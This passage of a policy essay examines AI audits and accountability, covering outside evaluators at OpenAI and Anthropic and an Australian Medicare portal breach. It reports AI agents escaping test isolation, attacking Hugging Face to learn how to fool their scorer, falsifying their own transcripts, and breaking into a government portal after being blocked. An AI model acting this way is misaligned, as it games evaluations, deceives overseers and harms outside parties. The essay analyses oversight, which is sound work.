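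That saving could be much larger in AI. An evaluator may need weeks to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, and each new team would have to start again. Returning factory auditors recorded only about 4% fewer violations, so if the effect were equally small in AI, the loss from replacing the whole team could outweigh the gain. Adding one newcomer to an experienced team would lose less, but the factory study can't show whether it would help, because it counted a team as returning if even one member had been there before.

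Finding violations is useful only if somebody corrects them. In *Code Contingencies*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when their auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, and improved most when both were true. This is compatible with the finding about returning auditors, because a buyer can offer to help a factory fix its problems and still send a new auditor to look for them.

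### Donors who seldom compare

A brand that overlooks bad conditions may lose customers when a newspaper reports them. People who give to charity have even less to lose from a poor choice, because they bear none of the harm if a programme fails. If the programme is meant to help people far away, they will probably never hear about the failure. Hope Consulting's *Money for Good* (2010), a survey of Americans with above-average incomes, found that about a third of donors did any research before giving and about 3% gave based on how charities' results compared.

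The survey covered charitable giving in general, much of it to causes close to home, so it can't show whether donors check less when the recipients are distant. It does suggest that concern for others seldom leads people to compare charities. The observers in Purcell and colleagues' experiment paid to protect a charity from dishonest instructions, but the experimenters had shown them the instructions, whereas donors have to look for evidence themselves. Specialists such as GiveWell can do this for them, but donors then have to decide whether to trust the specialist.

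### How far AI evaluation resembles these settings

AI evaluators have a conflict of interest similar to that of the auditors in Gujarat when the company they assess can decide whether to invite them back. Most other features of AI make these studies hard to repeat, and some would make the remedies harder to apply.

The studies in Java covered hundreds of villages, and those of supply chains covered thousands of factories. A trial with the leading AI companies would be far smaller. If six took part and a regulator assigned three at random to a new system of audits, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. Even if the audits had no effect, all three would do better than the other three by chance one time in 20. Researchers could get a larger sample by studying evaluators instead. For example, they could put known errors into mock risk reports, have a company pay a random half of the reviewers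 and a public fund pay the rest, and count the errors each group reported. That would show whether who pays reviewers affects what they report, but not whether companies would take more care in response. The small number of leading AI companies does make it easier to inspect them all. A government institute could plausibly do so, whereas Olken's trial needed audits of 283 villages.

Measurement is a harder problem. Gujarat had a numerical limit for emissions, and a second team could measure the same plant. But experts have no agreed test of how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon, so when two evaluators disagree, it may be impossible to say which deserves the bonus for accuracy. Paying for accuracy would work better for narrow claims, such as how often a fixed set of attacks gets past a model's safeguards.

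Olken's engineers could dig up a finished road and be confident that it was the one the village had built. Auditing an AI model is harder, partly because companies control access to their unreleased models and can replace a model within months. By the time an evaluator finishes a careful audit, hardly anyone may still use the system.

| Design feature | Evidence from other sectors | How well it would carry over to AI |
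|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the inspected firm chooses and pays the auditor | Strong for the Gujarat package as a whole (Duflo and colleagues); moderate for payment alone (Short and colleagues) | The conflict of interest is similar, but there are few qualified evaluators to choose from |
| A second team repeats some measurements | Part of the Gujarat package, so its separate effect is unknown | Well for narrow claims; poorly where experts don't agree on a test |
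| Every project expects an audit | Strong: about 8 points less missing spending (Olken) | Feasible with so few companies, but they may cut corners on whatever the audit leaves out |
| Auditors announce findings to people who can punish | Suggestive: larger effect before village elections (Olken) | Poorly while companies can keep findings confidential |
| The public is invited to monitor | Strong that it did little overall; suggestive that it protected wages (Olken) | Better for harms that users notice than for shared risks |
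| Comments bypass those in charge | Moderate: less missing spending when schools gave out the forms (Olken) | Fairly well, for example if staff can report directly to a regulator |
| New auditors replace familiar ones | Weak to moderate: returning auditors recorded 4% fewer violations (Short and colleagues) | Costly, because newcomers need time to learn a company's systems |
| Auditors have specific training | Moderate: more violations recorded (Short and colleagues) | Probably well, but training would go out of date quickly |

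## Case reports on outside evaluators inside AI companies

In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators work on their premises. Published accounts describe what these evaluators could see, who they could talk to and what they could say afterwards. The accounts cover only two companies, most come from people with a stake in the outcome, and nobody has run a field trial on AI evaluators.

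### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored them.

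These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The original plan was two days on site at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second, they noted that the data were incomplete. After each report, OpenAI invited them back for two more days.

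The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The agents' messages often contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned it was a name, usually for an agent that had been directing hundreds of others. If they had stopped after two days, they might have published an account of the attack that left out its main organiser.

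The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data meant to prove a successful hack. They thought the flag was useless because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained it. A company that thinks its agents wanted the answers might just guard the answers better, which would do little about agents that attack other companies to find out how a test works.

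The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. With three people on site for six days, each would have had to read more than 70 very long transcripts a day to cover them all. They instead left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Anyone who relies on the report is therefore relying on METR, which relied on AI agents for much of its analysis of what other AI agents had done.

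Some of the evidence was also false. The agents had looked for ways to tamper with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples METR saw were small, but the 7% figure excludes any tampering that METR didn't detect.

OpenAI set the inquiry's date range, and the investigators answered seven questions about what the agents had done. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had investigated, or what it planned to change. The investigators could therefore explain the agents' behaviour but not whether OpenAI had been careless. In Bovens's terms, the company did not have to justify its conduct.

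OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

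METR admitted, as it had in its *Frontier Risk Report*, that its relations with companies had affected its decisions about redactions. This time, it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. He or she wanted investigators to have the same access as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested a law requiring companies to submit to them after serious incidents. An investigator with legal powers would not have to worry about being invited back.

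### Pledges and minimum conditions

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI progress. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the first step in his plan was to bring in embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators whose staff work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

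Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that embedded evaluators should:

- be independent of the company, with no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on what they find;
- come from several organisations with different expertise, and be free to disclose where they disagree;
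- publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to time-limited redactions for purposes such as security and intellectual property;
- have protection against retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report;
- have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data that belong to customers and other third parties.

People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter in a personal capacity. All three organisations have since agreed to evaluate OpenAI or Anthropic. The signatories from these organisations had an interest in asking for generous terms, but their requests can easily be compared with the less generous terms that some of them later accepted.

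None of the letter's conditions covers who chooses the evaluators, so a company could still pick whichever independent evaluator it expected to be most lenient. The experiment in Gujarat took that choice away from the plants.

On September 29 Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much easier to keep than Altman's, because an auditor can be independent and still see very little. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its own evaluators in November. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

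Negotiations over the terms were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

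### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The table compares these arrangements with the letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. The information on Anthropic comes from CNA and Clubic. The information on OpenAI comes from thezvi, Mother Jones and an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

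| | Forum's minimum | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate, limited task for each assessor |
| Contact with employees | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
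| Internal messages | Same systems and tools as senior staff who do comparable work | Internal systems roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | No access to Slack, where staff message each other |
| Right to publish | Full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | After redaction; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Time-limited and for listed purposes only | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions; Apollo can explain the effect |
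| Funding | No reward that depends on findings | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment |
| Who selects staff | No condition | Anthropic chooses the evaluator | OpenAI chooses the assessors and often approves each team member |

METR gets its income from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, it would not lose a fee if it offended the company it assesses. But it could lose access, which it needs just as much, and donors may be less willing to support an evaluator that no leading company lets in.

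### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Each of OpenAI's assessors has a different task. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's own alignment tests, which check whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

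ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI offers assessors some of the same resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI does well on variety of expertise, which is one of the Forum's conditions. But critics say the terms fall far short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

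Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack. She values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders have missed. Slack would also show what staff say to each other when no assessor is present.

Apollo's rules for these conversations leave OpenAI with considerable control. Assessors approached by an employee who isn't on the approved list must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. An employee with a complaint about the company therefore can't raise it with them in private. A channel that runs through OpenAI will probably bring in few complaints, like the comment forms that village officials handed out in Java.

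Apollo may publish what it learns from employees, even in approved conversations, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a safeguard because readers will at least learn that something is missing. OpenAI is also not allowed to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

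The limits on scope are probably more serious than the lack of access to Slack. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". As in the August inquiry, the assessors will mostly examine the models and not the people who decide what to do with them.

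Two of the agreements also fit the Forum's conditions poorly. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed the letter asking for findings to be made public, but Transluce has accepted terms that prevent it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public has no other source of evidence about those models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

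OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

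The critics are right about the current terms. There are no standards, as Anthropic had also said in September, but none is needed to see that employees can normally message their colleagues and speak to them without permission. The critics could still prove wrong about where the programme is heading, because OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with about eight weeks of work that would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

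### Anthropic's terms under the same test

Anthropic's agreement with METR meets more of the Forum's conditions. Six METR employees have desks and company hardware, and METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and the company's practices without approval. But most descriptions of the terms come from Anthropic. METR has said its report will describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access, so readers will be able to compare the two accounts.

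Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models (the design of the networks) from METR. The Forum allows an exception for customers' data but not for architecture. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it, which leaves its own staff to decide when METR needs to know.

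METR's six-person team is also closed off from the rest of METR. Clubic reports that even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also stops the team from asking most of METR to check its reasoning.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, and that a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. More people would help with that, but bank examiners also work for a body that can impose penalties and that the bank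 did not choose. METR cannot impose penalties, and Anthropic invited it.

METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. The company plans three levels of access, with METR at the top. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, which are among the gravest risks the company describes. Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing a review it disliked. Anthropic also says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason not to offend the company now.

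The partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had announced a commercial partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 staff on Claude and set up a business group dedicated to it.

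This clearly breaks the Forum's condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. It may also break Anthropic's own rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients and could survive without Claude, but it has invested in selling Claude to businesses, and a report that the model is dangerous would make Claude harder to sell. Anthropic can hardly claim that Accenture is independent in the way METR is. It could reduce the problem by having another evaluator repeat some of Accenture's tests and publish both sets of results.

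### The first reports from inside Anthropic

METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5, but neither came from the embedded team. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work was separate from the embedded evaluations and had begun well before them. The terms for this work were also less favourable to METR, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

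The main report is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on the company's data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and data on computing power, and it interviewed about 15 staff within limits set in advance. In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but with considerable uncertainty. These figures come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length.

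By contrast, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be right, because someone can write code much faster and still have to wait for computers to run the experiments. An outsider who had only interviewed employees might have greatly overestimated the acceleration, but METR could compare their answers with the test scores.

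Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but without such access, nobody outside the company could have known how close the estimate was to 2.

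The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the review finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It came out 16 weeks after the date it covers, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. METR's other report partly makes up for the delay because it covers progress up to October.

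Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

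His second reason is serious, because a full account of how to accelerate AI research could cause the harm that METR is trying to assess. But it justifies withholding the evidence only from rival developers. Anthropic could show the unredacted report to a regulator or a second evaluator without publishing it. Thezvi wants Congress to subpoena it.

It isn't clear that the terms for the embedded team would have made much difference. They limit redactions to narrow categories and let METR object in public. But Anthropic lists computing and training as commercially sensitive, and a report on the speed of its research has to discuss both. The test will be whether METR publishes objections and whether Anthropic then gives way.

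Two reasons support taking the main finding seriously despite the redactions. First, the evidence changed the minds of people who knew the field well. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Second, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because rapid progress may well attract investors even though it alarms safety researchers, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November.

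The embedded evaluators don't appear to have published anything by the end of November. If OpenAI's assessors started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's story on Boise State Public Radio. All three have since said they fear the company is backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators. Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

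The reason for the dismissals is in dispute. NPR confirms the dismissals but doesn't give a cause. Thezvi writes that all three had been closely involved with METR's inquiry, and that the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether OpenAI was justified. These accounts don't establish that OpenAI fired them for talking to METR. They may have broken a reasonable rule about confidential information, or the company may have enforced a vague rule against people whose openness it disliked. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what they shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had authorised them to work with the evaluators.

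The three also have a grievance against OpenAI, so their criticism of its terms should be treated with some caution. But most of what they say agrees with what Von Arx and others concluded from the published terms. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, added an account from inside the company. He wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

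Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they will probably make other employees more careful. Someone who is unsure what she may tell an assessor now knows she could be fired for a mistake. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing rules on what staff may share with embedded assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

### Stronger audits

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and each company negotiated its own. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had proposed a more uniform system in January. They define an audit as rigorous checking by a third party of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

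- Level 1 is the best of what evaluators were doing when the paper came out. They rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems.
- Level 2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

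METR's terms at Anthropic go some way towards level 2, because they cover incidents and company practices as well as models. OpenAI's terms are closer to level 1. Apollo in particular may need OpenAI to confirm what OpenAI's employees say, which would make Apollo rely more on the company's statements, while level 2 is supposed to reduce that reliance. No one can judge what level of assurance the evaluators provide in either case until they publish.

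The paper also proposes safeguards that neither company's announcement establishes. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors. At present, OpenAI can compare how its four assessors behave under four different agreements and invite back whichever it finds easiest to work with. People who move between an AI company and an auditor would also have to wait before starting their new job. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

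The paper also calls for audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Otherwise, a company could keep citing a favourable review after replacing the model it covered. Anthropic's pace of training this summer shows how this could happen. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many contributors. Their organisations would gain work from such a system, but so would any competitor that met the standards.

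Only a law could make companies accept audits they don't want. Legislators have addressed the subject in Illinois, with SB 315, and in California, with AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The original SB 813 would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. Such a system would need a rule about who picks the certifier. If developers could choose, certifiers would compete for their business, much as auditors in Gujarat did before the reform.

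Courts can already compel companies to disclose information that embedded evaluators can't see. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches discovery, the state's lawyers could demand the internal messages that none of the four assessors can read.

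## Accountability to people who are far away or not yet born

Lawyers for the state of California may get to read OpenAI's internal messages, but most of the people an AI company could harm have nobody who can read such messages on their behalf, because they live in other countries or won't be born for decades.

Delegation usually corrects itself to some extent, because people harmed by a bad delegate can choose another. Patients change doctors, and voters remove governments. But suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in San Francisco and disables a Kenyan farmer's bank. She isn't the developer's customer, so she can't take her business elsewhere, and she can't vote in the United States. She had no way of knowing about the test beforehand, and the company doesn't have to answer her letters afterwards.

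The developer also has less reason to be careful. Suppose isolating its tests properly would cost $5 million and prevent an expected $50 million of harm, of which only $1 million would fall on the company. A company that counts only its own losses would save $4 million by skipping the precaution. As in the model where harm falls on other people, cheaper checks don't solve this. Somebody has to make the company expect to pay at least another $4 million for the harm.

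### Those who grant power and those who live with it

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, asked who has the right to hold the powerful to account when there is no global democracy. Under their delegation model, that right belongs to the people who entrusted an organisation with its power, while under their participation model it belongs to the people its actions affect.

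Voters in a democracy choose a government and then live under it, so the people who give it power are largely the people its decisions affect. For an AI company, these are mostly different people. Investors fund the company and a board appoints its managers, but the risks of its tests fall on anyone with an internet connection. The company can therefore be fully accountable to its investors and board while ignoring nearly everyone it endangers, and its investors might even punish it for being too careful.

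A call for "more accountability" can refer to either model. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board improves accountability to those who grant power, but helps the farmer only if the board cares about her. The participation model is hard to apply literally, though, because a new AI system affects almost everyone a little, and nobody could release one if everyone affected had a veto.

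Grant and Keohane identify seven types of mechanism for holding the powerful to account. Applied to an AI company, they look like this:

| Mechanism | Who could use it against an AI company |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers, who can discipline or dismiss their staff |
| Supervisory | A board or regulator that oversees the whole organisation |
| Fiscal | Funders, who can demand reports and withhold money |
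| Legal | Courts, and anyone with the right to bring a case |
| Market | Customers and investors, who can go elsewhere |
| Peer | Other developers and evaluators, who can criticise its work or refuse to cooperate |
| Public reputational | Anyone who can damage its good name |

The farmer can join in public criticism, and she may be able to sue if a court will hear her and she can prove whose agent attacked the bank. She has to leave the other five to people with their own priorities. Some of those people may act against her interests, since customers and investors often reward the developer that releases its models first.

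Both models can fail at once. *The meaning of accountability* (2007), a blog post about Grant and Keohane's paper, gives the example of international aid charities, which neither donors nor the poor effectively hold to account. The poor cannot withdraw the money, and donors seldom compare what charities achieve.

### Acting for people who cannot

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein offered a partial solution in *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007). On the standard view, holding someone to account includes being able to punish them, so the weak cannot hold the strong to account. Rubenstein thought this inequality was unlikely to disappear soon, so she looked for the best substitute. In what she calls surrogate accountability, a third party punishes the powerful on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. She thinks this is usually second best, and argues that we should judge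 it by different criteria from ordinary accountability.

Governments, courts, newspapers and charities can all act as surrogates. Clothing brands that pay for factory inspections on another continent can too, at least while a scandal would lose them customers. An embedded evaluator is a partial surrogate, because it can find things out for the public but can't penalise the company.

People have usually not chosen the surrogate that acts for them. *Self-Authorized Representatives* discusses the musician Bono, who claims to represent Africans' interests on AIDS, debt and trade, although no Africans elected him and he is not formally accountable to them. This is undemocratic by most standard accounts of democratic representation. The paper argues against dismissing such representatives entirely, because they may speak up for people whose experiences have historically gone unrepresented.

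If election can't make a surrogate legitimate, its legitimacy depends largely on the standard it enforces. Almost nobody wants AI agents breaking into their hospital's computers, so a surrogate can enforce a rule against it without asking people first. Other standards are more contentious. People with no doctor nearby might accept a medical chatbot that makes more mistakes than a campaigner in a rich country would tolerate. A surrogate should ask them before trying to have it banned. It should also publish its evidence, so that others can judge whether it is helping these people or using them.

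A surrogate can pursue its own ends by doing too much, as when a politician brings a weak case for publicity, or too little, as when a government drops a case to protect an investment. Doing too little is harder to notice because nobody sees the dropped case. But a surrogate with no interest in the matter may not act at all. Ideally, it would gain from preventing harm. If it gains only from catching offenders, it has a reason to let some offences happen, as in the inspection game.

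### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the portal blocked its access to some information. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen personal records.

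*Information Age*'s "Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach" (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The break-in took place early on June 19 in Canberra, when it was still June 18 in California. The other dates are also in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Who could demand an answer or impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke in | Apparently nobody | Nobody, since nobody knew |
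| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | OpenAI | OpenAI's own managers |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips | OpenAI | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, once it read the email |
| September 11 to 15 | Services Australia found the email and confirmed the flaw | OpenAI and the agency | The agency could ask for evidence |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it | OpenAI and the government | The government could question OpenAI and call the police |
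| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | Everyone | Parliament, the press and voters could now put pressure on both |
| October 6 | An inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney | Everyone | The inquiry could ask questions but not fine OpenAI for the hack |

For at least 29 days, only OpenAI's employees could have held anyone to account. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to *ITPro's Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some delay was reasonable because the review covered billions of runs, but OpenAI could have warned Services Australia about a possible security hole in the agency's website while it investigated. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to *Head Topics' Australia to introduce mandatory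 AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew of the breach then.

OpenAI had no legal duty to tell Australia about its agent's break-in. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies still decide whether to disclose such breaches, and that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring disclosure. The government's own systems had not detected the break-in, so Australians found out only because OpenAI searched its records and chose to report what it found.

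The government was slow too. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and the public wasn't told about the breach for another five days. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. The government was acting for the public, but it also owned the outdated portal that an AI agent had got into, so it had a reason to limit its own embarrassment.

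This may have affected how ministers described the breach. According to *The Free Press Journal's OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026), Marles said the agent had used three other official websites only "in a way that a member of the public might". But Information Age reported that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them. Parliament provided some check on the government when Senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence, and the minister responsible released it on November 23.

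OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026). The company seems unlikely to suffer more than bad publicity. In September, an article by Combs (2026) was headlined *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*. But by November Albanese was calling the hack minor, and Head Topics reported that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The government could have formally reported a crime, but the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that nobody had, and that they had therefore not opened an investigation.

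It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. Head Topics says the agent broke no current law, while ITPro notes that Australia prohibits computer intrusions. No court has considered the question. It is difficult partly because OpenAI says it never intended the hack, and existing law may not cover a company whose software commits a crime that no employee asked for.

### What Australia plans to change

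Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Australia plans to legislate in 2027 for an AI safety regulator that can test models independently and impose significant penalties. Officials will also consider a new criminal offence. According to *UA.News' Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a developer could be guilty if its model did harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant the model to misbehave.

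The third recommendation, quoted in *Bot Mutiny's Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, which is less definite than the headlines suggest. Services Australia, which had overlooked OpenAI's email, was one of the agencies that carried out the review. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, so the public can't tell how frankly the government examined its own part in the delay.

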